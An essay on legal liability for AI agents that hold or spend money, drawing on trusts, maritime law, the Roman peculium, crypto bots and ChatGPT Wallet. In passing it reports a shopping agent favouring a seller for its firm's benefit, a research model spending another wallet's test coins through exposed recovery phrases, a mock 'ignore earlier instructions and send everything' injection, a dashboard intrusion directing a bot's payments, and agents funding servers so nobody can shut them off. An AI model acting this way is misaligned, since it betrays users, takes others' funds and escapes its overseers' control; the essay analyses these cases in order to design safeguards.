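If the AI agent cannot owe a fiduciary duty, the firm that supplies it might. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a user asks for an item costing less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the firm has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

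Under the rule in *Boardman*, a fiduciary would also have to give up the benefit of that deal. Suppose the seller paid the company a commission of $40. Although the user lost only $25, she could claim the full $40 without proving any loss, because the company would have made an unauthorised profit from acting for her. That would remove the company's reason for steering her to the more expensive seller. The rule would not help much if she never found out about the commission, and few people will sue over $40.

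Providers of consumer AI services generally do not accept fiduciary duties in their standard terms, according to Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*. Marks (2026) argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the firm deploying the system should owe these duties within the scope of the job the system took on, and should not be able to disclaim them in standard terms. He thinks courts can start imposing them now, without legislation. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* would extend the duties to the firm that trained the underlying model, and calls for action by technical standards bodies, federal regulators and Congress.

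Marks's narrower version is easier to apply because the shopping service knows about its deal with the seller, whereas the firm that trained the model may not. But *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, while agency law assumes one principal and one agent. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that agency law does not yet have adequate tools for the hidden parties behind an AI agent, though she would adapt it rather than abandon it. If the model's trainer had secretly taught it to prefer certain sellers, a duty that bound only the shopping service would not cover the trainer.

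### A human trustee for an AI project

A human or a company can hold assets on trust for an AI project without any change in the law, because the trustee is an ordinary legal person who owns the money and answers for the debts. The question of how to hold such assets has come up in practice with the cryptocurrency associated with Truth Terminal, an AI chatbot.

The AI system cannot be the beneficiary, since it cannot own anything, including a right to benefit from a trust. The trust has to benefit people, such as the project's developers or donors, or serve a purpose, such as paying for the system's computing. If it serves a purpose, somebody has to be able to enforce the trust. A developer who has that role and also sells computing to the trust would have a reason to approve inflated bills.

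The trustee might let the AI system choose the investments, as in Solum's second stage. Trustees must not delegate their main decisions without authority. Solum thought that following a program's advice would probably be allowed if the settlor had asked for it, because the trustee would be using the program as an instrument. The trustee would still own the assets and have to answer for the result.

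Suppose the system orders £100,000 of computing for the trust when the fund holds £60,000. In England, a trustee who has authorised the purchase and has not excluded her liability owes the supplier the full amount. If she set sensible spending limits and checked the system's work, she has a good case for taking the £60,000 from the fund and would pay the remaining £40,000 herself. If she gave the system the key to the wallet and stopped paying attention, a judge may decide that she incurred the debt improperly. She would then have to pay the whole £100,000 herself, and if she could not, the supplier might get nothing from the fund, even though it still held £60,000.

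## Ships and Roman slaves: claims limited to an asset or a fund

Shipping law gives many creditors a direct claim on the asset, which a trust's creditors lack. If a ship owned by a Singapore company wrecks a pier in Savannah, the pier's owner can ask an American court to seize the ship and sell it, without pursuing the company in Singapore. In Rome, slaves ran shops and workshops, but nobody could sue a slave, so magistrates let creditors sue the master, often for no more than the value of a fund that the slave managed.

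### How a creditor sues a ship

A claim in rem, Latin for "against the thing", names the ship itself as the defendant. In the United States, lenders with a mortgage on the ship and anyone with a maritime lien can bring one, according to Seward & Kissel's *Maritime Attachment and Vessel Arrest in the US*. A maritime lien is a right over the ship that arises from events such as a collision, a rescue at sea or an unpaid fuel bill. If the owner sells the ship, the lien generally stays with it.

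The claimant asks a court for a warrant, and a marshal takes custody of the ship, a step called arrest. The owner can usually get the ship back by providing a bond or guarantee, which replaces the ship as the source of payment. If the owner does nothing, the court can sell the ship and divide the proceeds among the claimants. Practical Law's *Maritime Attachment* explains that American law offers such remedies because ships move and most shipowners are based abroad.

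How much each claimant receives depends on the order of payment as well as the sale price. Suppose an American ship sells for $10 million. The costs of keeping and selling it come out first, say $500,000, and the crew's unpaid wages take another $500,000. The owner of a boat that the ship hit claims $6 million and gets all of it. That leaves $3 million for a bank owed $8 million on its mortgage, and nothing for a supplier who sold fuel for the ship on credit after the bank recorded the mortgage. The bank and the supplier can still sue the shipowner for the rest, if the owner has any other money.

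On 13 November 2026 the tanker *Atlantic Asphalt* hit a docked river cruise ship in New Orleans with about 240 people aboard. The Maritime Executive's *Judge Denies Release of Tanker as Owners Seek to Limit Liabilities* reports that ten days later a federal judge refused to release the tanker from detention, although its lawyers argued that the steering had failed without warning. Claimants had already filed 13 lawsuits. Detention keeps a valuable asset within the court's reach, even when it is not an arrest by a claimant.

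*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests that courts could treat some AI agents like ships. It describes a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the system caused harm, a court could seize its operating capital or "arrest" its core software.

Seizing an AI agent's capital is more promising than seizing its program. A ship is a single large object that must eventually enter a port, whereas somebody can run another copy of a program in another country. The program may also fetch very little at auction if anyone can download it. Money is easier to reach, at least when a bank or cryptocurrency exchange holds it and a court can order that firm to freeze the account.

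### The cap on a shipowner's liability

Claims in rem help creditors, but a separate rule protects shipowners. The U.S. Code's *General limit of liability* caps an owner's liability for many kinds of loss at the value of the ship and its "pending freight", meaning the earnings from that voyage. The cap applies only if the loss happened without the owner's "privity or knowledge", which roughly means personal involvement in the cause or awareness of it. An owner might keep the cap if a competent captain made one bad turn, but not if the owner knowingly sent the ship out with faulty steering. For deaths and injuries, anything the captain or the owner's managing agent knew before the voyage began also counts as the owner's knowledge.

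UK P&I Club's *US Limitation of Liability Act (46 USC section 183)* explains that an owner must prove its lack of privity or knowledge and set up a fund for the capped amount. In return, it can get an injunction that forces all the claimants into one case. The ship is valued as it stands after the collision, so more damage to the ship can mean a smaller fund.

Congress passed the original law in 1851 to encourage investment in American shipping. An owner in Boston could do little to supervise a captain in the Pacific, and one disaster could ruin the owner. Today an owner can track the ship by satellite, call the captain and buy insurance, so both reasons for the law are weaker.

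### $97,772 for the *Titanic*

The *Titanic*'s owner, the Oceanic Steam Navigation Company, asked a New York court to apply the cap in October 1912. All that remained of the ship was fourteen lifeboats, worth about $4,520. The company added $2,073.13 in cargo charges and $85,212.41 in passenger fares, so fares made up more than nine-tenths of the proposed fund of $91,805.54.

The court later fixed the value at $97,772.12, according to the final decree in *Limitation of Liability Hearings* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 1916). By April 1913 claimants had filed 651 claims for about $16.6 million. If they had proved all of them and the cap had held, they would have received about 0.6 cents for each dollar claimed, or roughly $294 on a $50,000 claim.

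Two claimants objected that American law should not apply to a British ship on the high seas. This mattered because British law capped liability according to a ship's tonnage, which did not fall when the ship sank. But in 1914 the US Supreme Court held, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw, that American law determined how much claimants could recover in American courts.

The case went to trial in 1915 and ended in a settlement. The Library of Congress's *110 Years Later* (2022) gives the total as $664,000. This was nearly seven times the capped fund but about 4 per cent of what the claimants had asked for. In exchange, the claimants accepted that the company had no privity or knowledge of any negligence, and the court returned the fund to the company. The judge entered that finding because the parties had agreed to it, so the court never tested whether the company qualified for the cap. The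 size of the settlement suggests that the company thought it might lose.

Congress has since set a minimum fund for death and injury claims involving most seagoing ships. If the ordinary fund is too small to pay those claims, the owner must make at least $420 per ton available for them. For a ship of about 46,000 tons, the size of the *Titanic*, that is roughly $19 million, even if only the lifeboats survive.

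### The Baltimore bridge

The container ship *Dali* lost power and hit Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge on 26 March 2024, killing six road workers. Six days later its owner, Grace Ocean, and its operator, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court to cap their liability at about $43.7 million, the estimated value of the damaged ship.

The companies have since agreed to pay Maryland $2.25 billion, more than 50 times the proposed cap, in a May settlement recorded in the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026). Simpson's *Ship Owner Seeks Dismissal of Economic Loss Claims From Baltimore Bridge Collapse* (2026) reports that they had earlier settled the federal government's claim for cleanup costs for $102 million. They also settled with the families of the dead workers for undisclosed sums. Even the Maryland settlement is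 at best about half the cost of a new bridge, which the ABA Journal puts at $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion.

The judge was due to decide on the cap in the first phase of a trial in June 2026, as The Maritime Executive's *Victims’ Families Settle on the Eve of the Dali Civil Trial* explains. But most of the remaining claimants settled in the final week, and he postponed the trial indefinitely, according to Associated Press' *Judge postpones civil trial over deadly collapse of Baltimore’s Key Bridge* (2026). The companies admitted no wrongdoing in the civil settlements, but they would have had little reason to pay Maryland $2.25 billion if they had been confident the cap would hold. The state said it had considered the companies' insurance limits before settling. Those limits are a better guide to what a claimant can recover than the price of a damaged ship.

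On 25 August the judge dismissed most of the remaining claims for economic loss. Simpson (2026), in *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy*, explains that a 1927 Supreme Court decision bars claims for purely economic losses by people whose own property was undamaged, so longshoremen who lost work when the port closed had no claim. The dismissal was unrelated to the cap. The city can still sue over a water main under the river, the county can try to prove a claim for its waterways and shoreline, and four cargo claims continue. By then, claimants had settled or dropped all but 10 of the original 54 claims, according to The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims*.

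Two disputes about fault remain. Prosecutors accuse the ship's operator of knowingly relying on an improper fuel pump and lying about it to investigators, which the operator denies. WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* reports that the criminal trial is due in October 2027. Maryland plans to pursue the shipbuilder, Hyundai Heavy Industries. Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that the ship's owner and manager have already sued it and are appealing the dismissal of their case.

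### A fund the slave managed and the master owned

Roman law treated slaves as property, and they could own nothing. But many masters let a slave manage a fund, the *peculium*, which might include cash, tools, goods for sale and even other slaves. The master owned everything in it and could take it back.

If a slave bought cloth on credit and did not pay, the merchant had nobody to sue under the older law. The praetor, the magistrate in charge of civil lawsuits, solved this by giving creditors several kinds of action against the master. The jurist Gaius described them in his *Institutes*, a second-century AD textbook. Suppose the merchant is owed 1,000 and the fund contains 600.

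If the slave made the deal on his own initiative, the master was liable only up to the value of the fund, so the merchant got at most 600. But the master could first deduct whatever the slave owed him. If the slave owed him 200, the merchant could get at most 400, and if the slave owed him 700, the merchant got nothing.

A master who knew that the slave was trading with the fund lost this advantage. He had to share the trading stock and its profits among all the creditors, including himself, in proportion to what they were owed. Suppose the slave owed 1,000 to the merchant and 200 to the master, and the whole fund of 600 was trading stock. The fund covered half of the claims, so the merchant received 500 and the master 100. A creditor who thought the master had divided the money unfairly could sue him.

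The master was liable for the full 1,000 if he had ordered the deal. Gaius explained that the merchant had then relied on the master's credit, not the slave's. The same was true if the master had put the slave in charge of a shop or a ship and the deal was part of that job. The amount in the fund and the slave's debts to the master made no difference.

The table shows what the merchant would recover, assuming the whole fund is trading stock, there are no other creditors and the master can pay.

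| Situation | Master is owed nothing | Master is owed 200 | Master is owed 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave acted on his own initiative | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| Master knew of the trade | 600 | 500 | 353 |
| Master ordered the deal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Master appointed the slave to the business | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Sharing sometimes left the merchant worse off. If only 300 of the 600 was trading stock and the master was owed 200, the merchant's share would be 250. Claiming against the whole fund would give him 400, after the master deducted his 200. Gaius noted that creditors in this position could choose either claim. But when several creditors claimed against the whole fund, the first to win judgment had priority, so a slower one might get nothing.

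A master also had to pay for any benefit he received. If the slave borrowed 1,000 and spent 700 of it repairing the master's house, the lender could recover the 700 from the master even if the fund was empty, and could claim the other 300 from the fund.

Other rules dealt with obvious ways of cheating creditors. A master who dishonestly removed money from the fund remained liable for what he had taken. If the slave died or the master sold him, creditors still had a year to sue. A modern version would need similar rules for a firm that empties an AI agent's wallet or deletes the agent after a bad trade.

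A master could limit a shop manager's authority by putting up a notice. The jurist Ulpian wrote that it had to be in front of the shop, in clear letters and in a language that local people could read. Merchants dealing with an AI agent need the same kind of information about its mandate, in a form that their software can check before accepting an order.

### What slavery does to the comparison

The Roman rules worked partly because the slave was a person with judgment and a lot to lose. Some slaves bought their freedom with money from the fund, so they had good reason to manage it well, and a master could beat a slave who lost money. The law let masters use the slave's intelligence while denying him the right to keep what he earned or to leave.

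The comparison is therefore a poor basis for deciding how to treat AI systems. If some of them turn out to have interests that matter morally, Roman law offers no help, since it disregarded the interests of people who plainly had them. The Roman experience is also weaker evidence that a fund will encourage good behaviour, because an AI agent may have no interest in whether its fund grows or disappears.

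The rules on dividing money between the master and outside creditors are easier to separate from slavery. Gaius also applied them to sons, because even an adult Roman son could own almost nothing while his father was alive. The son was a free citizen, and creditors could sue him too, although he usually had nothing to pay them with.

These rules all applied to contracts. If a slave stole something or damaged someone's property, the master could either pay the damages or hand the slave over to the victim. Like giving up a ship, this limited the owner's loss to the value of what was surrendered, but here that was a human being. The rule also wouldn't help the victim of a faulty AI agent, who has no use for a copy of it.

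### A fund behind each AI agent

The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo was discussing a "digital peculium" for robots by the early 2010s. A fund or an insurance policy would back each AI agent, and a register could show merchants how much is available. A user, firm or trustee would own the fund.

*Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability*, from the newsletter Digital Bytes, proposes a recent version. A digitally signed mandate would name the principal and list what the AI agent may buy and with whom it may deal. The money would sit in a separate wallet with limits on each transaction and on the running total. A human would have to approve borrowing or anything above a threshold, and an insurer could set a premium based on the most the agent could lose.

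Supporters can reasonably say that this makes delegation safer for both sides. A user who gives an AI agent $500 knows roughly what she is risking, and a merchant can check the fund before giving credit. But the Roman rules limited the master's liability less often than the phrase "digital peculium" might suggest. A firm that has an AI agent run its online shop looks like a master who put a slave in charge of a business, and that master owed the full 1,000. Digital Bytes largely accepts this, arguing that a principal who gives the agent more authority should face more liability. It adds that a separate fund would not automatically exclude claims such as fraud or negligence.

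The fund could therefore be a guaranteed minimum, with the firm still liable for anything above it, or a maximum on what anyone can recover. A minimum helps creditors without taking anything away from them. A maximum, like the American limit on trustees' liability, is harder on injured strangers than on merchants who chose to deal with the firm.

The fund's designer must also decide where the firm's own claims rank among those of other creditors. Suppose an AI agent owes a merchant $1,000, its fund contains $600 and the firm says the agent owes it $700 for computing. If the firm can deduct its bill first, as a Roman master could, the merchant gets nothing. If the two share the fund in proportion to their claims, the merchant gets about $353, but the firm could still reduce his share by inflating its bill. Paying the firm last would give him the whole $600, and that seems the best rule when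 the firm sets its own prices.

The fund also needs protection from the firm's other creditors. A Roman master's creditors could generally reach the *peculium*, because he owned it. The solution is asset partitioning, which keeps one pool of assets legally separate so that only some creditors can reach it. A trust is one way to do this.

### How large the fund must be

The size of the fund is fairly simple to calculate for ordinary purchases. If an AI agent can spend up to $500 on each order and have at most 20 unpaid orders at once, a fund of $10,000 covers every price it could owe. The register would have to set money aside for each order, or 20 merchants might all rely on the same $500. An agent that pays at the checkout needs no fund to cover the price.

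Accidents are harder, because the amount of damage may not depend much on the agent's budget. An AI agent with $500 to spend and access to a company's records could delete data worth millions. The *Dali* likewise caused damage that cost far more than the ship was worth.

Spending limits also have to cover the running total. Digital Bytes recounts that in 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million mistaken orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The loss averaged only about $115 per order, so a limit on each order might not have helped, but a limit on the total could have stopped the software within minutes.

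Insurance can provide much more cover than separate funds for the same money. If 10,000 AI agents each had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss in a given year, giving each a $1 million fund would tie up $10 billion. An insurer would expect about one claim a year, so an annual premium of $100 per agent would cover the average loss, though not the insurer's costs or reserves.

But this works only if the failures are mostly independent. If the agents use the same model and a faulty update makes 1,000 of them fail in the same week, the claims come to $1 billion, against $1 million in premiums. A legislator who requires insurance therefore has to check that each agent has a policy and that the insurer could pay the claims if many agents failed at once.

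Legislators could also borrow the idea of a minimum per ton. Tonnage is only a rough guide to how much harm a ship can do, but it is easy to measure and hard to hide. For an AI agent, the minimum might depend on how much money it can move in a day and which systems it can change. The minimum would have to apply to all of a firm's agents combined, or the firm could reduce it by splitting the work among many agents with small funds.

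## AI agents that have held cryptocurrency

The people behind three well-known AI agents, Truth Terminal, AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde, were in a position similar to that of a Roman master, who owned everything in the fund that his slave managed. They differed greatly from one another in how much control they kept over the money.

Two of these bots grew rich through memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on a joke or an internet character. Anyone can create a memecoin in minutes, and its price depends almost entirely on how much attention it gets. The creator can send coins to any wallet with a public address without the recipient's consent, so promoters send them to popular bots in the hope of publicity.

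### Truth Terminal's fortune

Andy Ayrey built Truth Terminal by training an open-weight Llama model on his conversations with a version of Claude Opus. The bot posted on X, often about a mock religion from conversations between AI models. Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent*, recounts that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in Bitcoin. An unknown person later created GOAT, a memecoin inspired by the religion. An X user invited the bot to give a wallet address so that it could receive some, and the bot replied with one. Its wallet came to hold about 1.93 million GOAT, worth just over $1 million when the price reached $0.52 on 20 October 2024.

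Truth Terminal, which people called the first AI millionaire, could not spend money on its own. Ayrey said he controlled the wallet. Many people tried to trick the bot into sending them money, which Lazar calls pointless because the bot could act only through Ayrey. Ayrey could stop any transfer, and nobody stole anything.

Some buyers of GOAT lost money. The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* describes how the bot misspelled "groups" in a post and traders decided that a human must be writing its messages. The price fell by nearly 60 per cent, to $0.21. Ayrey answered that the bot wrote all its own posts and that its spelling got worse the more it read X. A buyer who had paid $0.52 and sold at $0.21 had no claim on the bot's wallet, because a GOAT token was not a share in it. She might have sued someone for lying to her about the coin, but not for a typing error.

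### A keeper who owned the same coin

Ayrey also disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT himself, worth about $490,000, and had never traded any. His interests and the project's often coincided, since a higher price raised the value of both his coins and the bot's. But if the project needed cash, the best course might have been to sell the bot's GOAT while the price was high, and a large sale would have reduced the value of Ayrey's own coins.

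Ayrey also had some influence over the price. He chose which posts the bot replied to. He said he did not inject messages into its prompts, but he told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selected among branches of its output and steered towards novelty. Someone who picks the most striking of several drafts can move a price without writing any of them, although there is no evidence that Ayrey did this for profit.

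As safeguards, he disclosed his holding and promised not to sell until he had published a roadmap, a research paper and an artist's statement. In a post quoted in IQ.wiki's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)*, he wrote that he hoped to benefit from the coin but that trading on his inside knowledge would go against his integrity. Disclosure let buyers take his holding into account, but nobody else had to approve a sale, so keeping the promise was up to him.

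By January 2025 Truth Terminal's wallets contained more than 500 kinds of memecoin, worth $43 million on paper. According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, existing law treated them as Ayrey's personal property. Vasileva (2025) reports in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the assets to Truth Terminal without giving Ayrey an outsized tax bill. At a 30 per cent rate, for example, tax on $43 million would be about $13 million. He would have had to pay that in ordinary money, and selling enough coins to raise it could have destroyed their price.

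Ayrey's solution was a foundation to hold the wallets and the project's intellectual property. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) summarises his statement, which presented the foundation as a short-term step towards making the bot an autonomous entity. Present law allows only the first step. A foundation with its own legal personality can own coins, but the bot cannot. A purpose trust could have done much the same job as the foundation.

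Once the coins belong to a foundation, its managers also owe it a duty of loyalty and must put its interests first. While Ayrey owned the coins himself, he owed nobody a fiduciary duty over them and could favour his own interests.

That same month, Ayrey and the project's financial committee agreed to sell part of the bot's holding of another memecoin, Fartcoin, to an anonymous buyer. Vasileva puts the amount at 15 million coins, worth about $22 million at the market price of $1.45, though a private buyer may have paid less. According to IQ.wiki, the proceeds could go towards buying more GOAT. If Ayrey still had his 1.25 million GOAT, those purchases would have supported the price of his own coins. Buying GOAT may still have been sensible, because it was the coin most closely tied to the bot, but a fiduciary who owns a coin should leave the decision to buy more of it to people who own none.

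### The AIXBT break-in

AIXBT is an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets. On 18 March 2025 someone gained access to its dashboard, the control panel its operators used, and the agent sent away 55 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum network. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the bot's maintainer, known online as 0rxbt, blamed the break-in and said the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". The article also mentions malicious prompting, which is compatible with the maintainer's explanation if the intruder used the dashboard to instruct the bot.

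On that reading, a more sceptical AI model might not have helped, because the order came through a channel that the bot's operators used. The intruder also did not need the key. The team could stop transfers, but it paused the dashboard and moved to new keys only after the 55 ETH was gone.

The people running the project presumably owned the coins in what 0rxbt called the "simulation wallet", so the loss fell on them. They would have a good claim against the intruder if they could find him. Holders of the AIXBT token would struggle to sue for the missing ETH, even if the news lowered the price of their tokens, because the token gives them access to a market-analysis service, not a share of the wallet.

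Token holders' interests also differ from the team's in explaining the loss. A team whose token depends on the bot's reputation has a reason to blame a stolen login rather than a gullible bot. The Block said the event looked like either a scam or an exploit. 0rxbt may well have been right, but token holders had to rely on the team's account of its own failure. An outside investigator with access to the dashboard's records would have been more convincing.

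### Lobstar Wilde's gift

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave his bot, Lobstar Wilde, much more freedom. On 20 February 2026 he announced that it had a wallet containing $50,000 of the cryptocurrency SOL and instructions to turn it into $1 million and make no mistakes. Strangers soon created a memecoin called LOBSTAR, gave the bot 5 per cent of the supply, and arranged for its wallet to receive fees whenever people traded the coin. The bot began sending small amounts to users who asked for help, usually with an insult.

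Two days later a user called "treasure David" wrote that a lobster had given his uncle tetanus and that he needed 4 SOL, roughly $300, for treatment. The bot sent him all of its LOBSTAR, about 53 million coins. It then posted that it had meant to give a beggar four dollars.

SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* summarises Pash's explanation. The software crashed because a tool's name was too long, and it could not save its working memory. After the restart, the bot still had its personality files and long-term notes, but no record of the 53 million coins it already owned. It bought a small amount of LOBSTAR to give away, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it. Another X user suggested a simpler cause, that the bot meant to send 52,439 coins and misread the figure by a factor of a thousand. Pash's version deserves more weight because he had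 access to the bot's files, but either error would have produced the same transfer.

The size of the loss depends on how one values the coins. ForkLog (2026) puts them at about $250,000 when the bot sent them and $440,000 after the price had risen, while SolanaFloor puts them at about $441,000 at the time of the transfer. David sold them within about fifteen minutes for roughly $40,000, because there were too few buyers. Pash probably could not have raised much more by selling them as fast. Truth Terminal's $43 million may likewise be more than a quick sale would have raised.

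Pash is the obvious person to claim the coins back, because the strangers had given them away and no longer owned them. English courts can undo a gift if the giver made a serious enough mistake and it would be unjust for the recipient to keep it. Pash could argue that he never intended to let the bot give away everything at once. David could reply that Pash had chosen to let it hand out coins as it pleased. Even if the story about the uncle was false, it would not explain the size of the transfer, because David asked for only 4 SOL. David could also argue that he should repay no more than the $40,000 he received.

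Pash may not have wanted the coins back very much. The story helped produce about $42 million of trading in LOBSTAR within 24 hours, which generated fees for the bot's wallet. By the end of the weekend the wallet reportedly held more than $300,000, six times what he had put in. Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The profit does not prove that, and Pash's technical account is plausible, but there was a conflict of interest, because the wallet earned fees whether people bought or sold, while those who had bought LOBSTAR needed its price to rise.

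### Controls outside the bot

Pash wrote that developers should shape an agent's personality and motives rather than tell it what it must not do. He was right that prohibitions in a prompt are weak. When Coinbase launched a tool for giving AI agents wallets, the cryptocurrency critic Molly White posted a mock command telling such an agent to ignore its earlier instructions and send her everything (*Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*). But a developer can also put the limits outside the agent, where they can't be changed by a message to the agent or a lapse in its memory.

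To limit a bot's payments, the developer keeps the full key away from the AI model. The bot sends a payment request to a separate program, or to a wallet whose rules the blockchain itself enforces. That program checks the amount and the recipient, and signs only if the request passes. If the bot has the full key, it can skip the check.

A spending cap would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer. The intended gift was worth at most about 70,000 LOBSTAR, so a cap of 100,000 per transfer would have allowed it and blocked one of 53 million. The program enforcing the cap also needs a limit on the running total, like the one that could have stopped Knight Capital's faulty software. It must check the balance and the amount independently, because if it relies on the bot's figure of $300 for a payment, the cap won't catch an error in that figure.

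A cap would have helped at AIXBT only if the dashboard could not raise it. Changing any limit should require a separate login and, ideally, another person's approval.

Requiring several signatures spreads the power to pay among several keys. If the bot, Pash and an independent colleague had each held a key, and any payment above $1,000 had needed two signatures, the bot could still have proposed sending 53 million coins. But Pash or the colleague would have had to approve the payment, and either would probably have noticed the number. Truth Terminal's risk was its keeper's conflict of interest, so a useful second signature would have come from someone other than Ayrey who owned no GOAT. Keeping two keys on the same computer adds little protection, since one break-in can expose both.

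A list of approved recipients suits a bot that pays the same few suppliers. It would probably have stopped the AIXBT transfer, because the intruder's address would not have been on the list. A strict list would not work for a bot whose act is giving coins to strangers, so that bot would need a low limit on payments to new recipients instead. Neither kind of list prevents bad trades. ForkLog mentions an executive who gave an AI agent a portfolio and told it to make $1 million. The agent tried 25 strategies and lost all the money, presumably through trades rather than payments to the wrong recipients.

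A delay holds a large payment for, say, 24 hours, during which the keeper can cancel it. The AIXBT team noticed the problem and acted, so even an hour's delay might have saved the 55 ETH. The delay has to come before the payment because a recipient can sell quickly, as David did within 15 minutes of receiving his coins. A trading bot may miss the price it wanted because of a delay, but delaying a gift does almost no harm.

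The simplest protection is to limit how much the bot can lose. Its own wallet holds enough for a day's work, and the rest stays in a reserve wallet whose keys the bot cannot use. AIXBT seems to have had a similar arrangement, since 0rxbt said the intruder did not reach the other core systems. Pash could easily have divided his original $50,000 this way, but the LOBSTAR was sent unsolicited to the bot's public address. To protect it, he would have needed a rule that automatically moved anything above a set balance into the reserve.

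### The claim that whoever has the key owns the money

Some writers extend the cryptocurrency slogan "not your keys, not your coins" to AI. Blockworks' *Crypto's final use case* notes that many computers controlled by AI agents already hold private keys, and imagines the agents using the money to pay for servers so that nobody can turn them off. The slogan is sound as a practical warning, because a court cannot recover coins if nobody can produce the key.

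If holding the key to cryptocurrency were enough to own it, though, theft would be impossible. The AIXBT intruder would have owned the 55 ETH as soon as it reached his wallet, and he would have had nothing to answer for. *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet's Sepolia Test Funds* (Jones, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research model found recovery phrases exposed in public and spent another wallet's test coins. By the same reasoning, the model would have owned those coins.

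Under the theory, Truth Terminal would not be a millionaire, because Ayrey controlled the wallet and would therefore own its contents. That possibility worried his lawyers.

Lobstar Wilde is the best case for the theory because it sent the coins without asking anyone. But being able to send coins does not prove ownership, just as a cashier who can empty the till does not own the money in it. Pash had supplied the wallet and the $50,000, and he could restart the bot or rewrite its files. If he had gone bankrupt that weekend, his creditors would have had a strong claim to whatever was in the wallet. The bot could not have contested that claim in court or sued David to recover the coins, as an owner could.

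That power still matters. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes the view that a transfer creates a new asset. If so, the coins may have become David's as soon as he received them, leaving Pash with at most a personal claim for their value. If Pash had died on the day of the gift, his heirs would have inherited the wallet, but the bot could have kept giving away what was in it until they found out how to switch the bot off.

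## AI agents that buy and sign contracts for a user

Nik Pash's bot could give away 53 million coins without asking him. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, gives an AI agent much less freedom, because the user approves every purchase. But each purchase is a contract that usually binds the user even if the agent chose badly. OpenAI expects users to stop approving purchases one by one. It will then matter much more who bears the loss when an agent stays within its budget but gets the rest of its instructions wrong.

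### Buying a suitcase with ChatGPT Wallet

Suppose a subscriber asks her dot, one of OpenAI's personal agents, to find a cabin suitcase for under $200. The dot fills a basket at an online shop, and she reviews it and approves the purchase. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, explains that the card network issues a payment token only after this approval. The token has its own card number, security code and expiry date, so neither the dot nor the shop sees her real card details. The approval also creates a record of what she allowed the dot to buy.

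This procedure prevents the dot from paying for something the user has never seen. It protects her less from a poor choice, because the approval screen shows the $180 suitcase in the basket but not the equally good $140 one that the dot passed over.

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on the day of the launch, make users responsible for transactions that their agents carry out. Users must set appropriate limits, monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with the bank or payment provider. Separate terms for the Wallet also apply. The general terms may not settle who is liable if a user sues OpenAI, since courts may scrutinise a company's attempt to disclaim responsibility for an AI agent that it designed or controlled, according to a law firm's analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

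Card protections are useful against thieves and bad merchants. Federal law limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, and lets her dispute a charge for goods that never arrive or are not what the seller agreed to supply. In June, Visa said it would apply essentially its usual rules to disputes over AI agents' purchases, Fortune reported. Those rules should help if an agent buys a suitcase that arrives with a broken wheel. They are less likely to help if the suitcase is as described but too big for the cabin because the agent misread the airline's size limit and the user approved the purchase without checking.

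Constantin reports that OpenAI eventually expects users to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Wagman (2026), a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, welcomes this in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* She argues that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. Users would no longer decide on each payment, and card disputes depend heavily on what happened when the user made that decision.

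### How software can bind its user

In the late 1990s, American lawyers worked out the basic rules for contracts made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Under the act, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew about the deal or read its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

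Neither statute makes the program a party to the contract. Hoppe (2026), in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*, explains that American law has to attribute everything an AI agent does to a human or a company, even actions that neither its user nor its developer intended. Ordinarily, a merchant will say that the user is bound because she chose the agent and gave it a way to pay.

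Her case is stronger if the merchant knew about a limit. Suppose her dot shows the merchant a mandate for one suitcase costing up to $200, and the merchant accepts an order for $900. The merchant could hardly claim it reasonably believed she had authorised the purchase. A limit that only the dot can see protects her much less. Similarly, a Roman master's limits on his shop manager protected him much less if he never put up a notice of them.

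UETA also has a rule on errors, but it was written for people clicking on websites. Suppose a customer types 10 instead of 1 and the shop's program gives her no chance to correct it. She can cancel the order if she promptly tells the shop, takes reasonable steps to return the goods and has had no benefit from them. The shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

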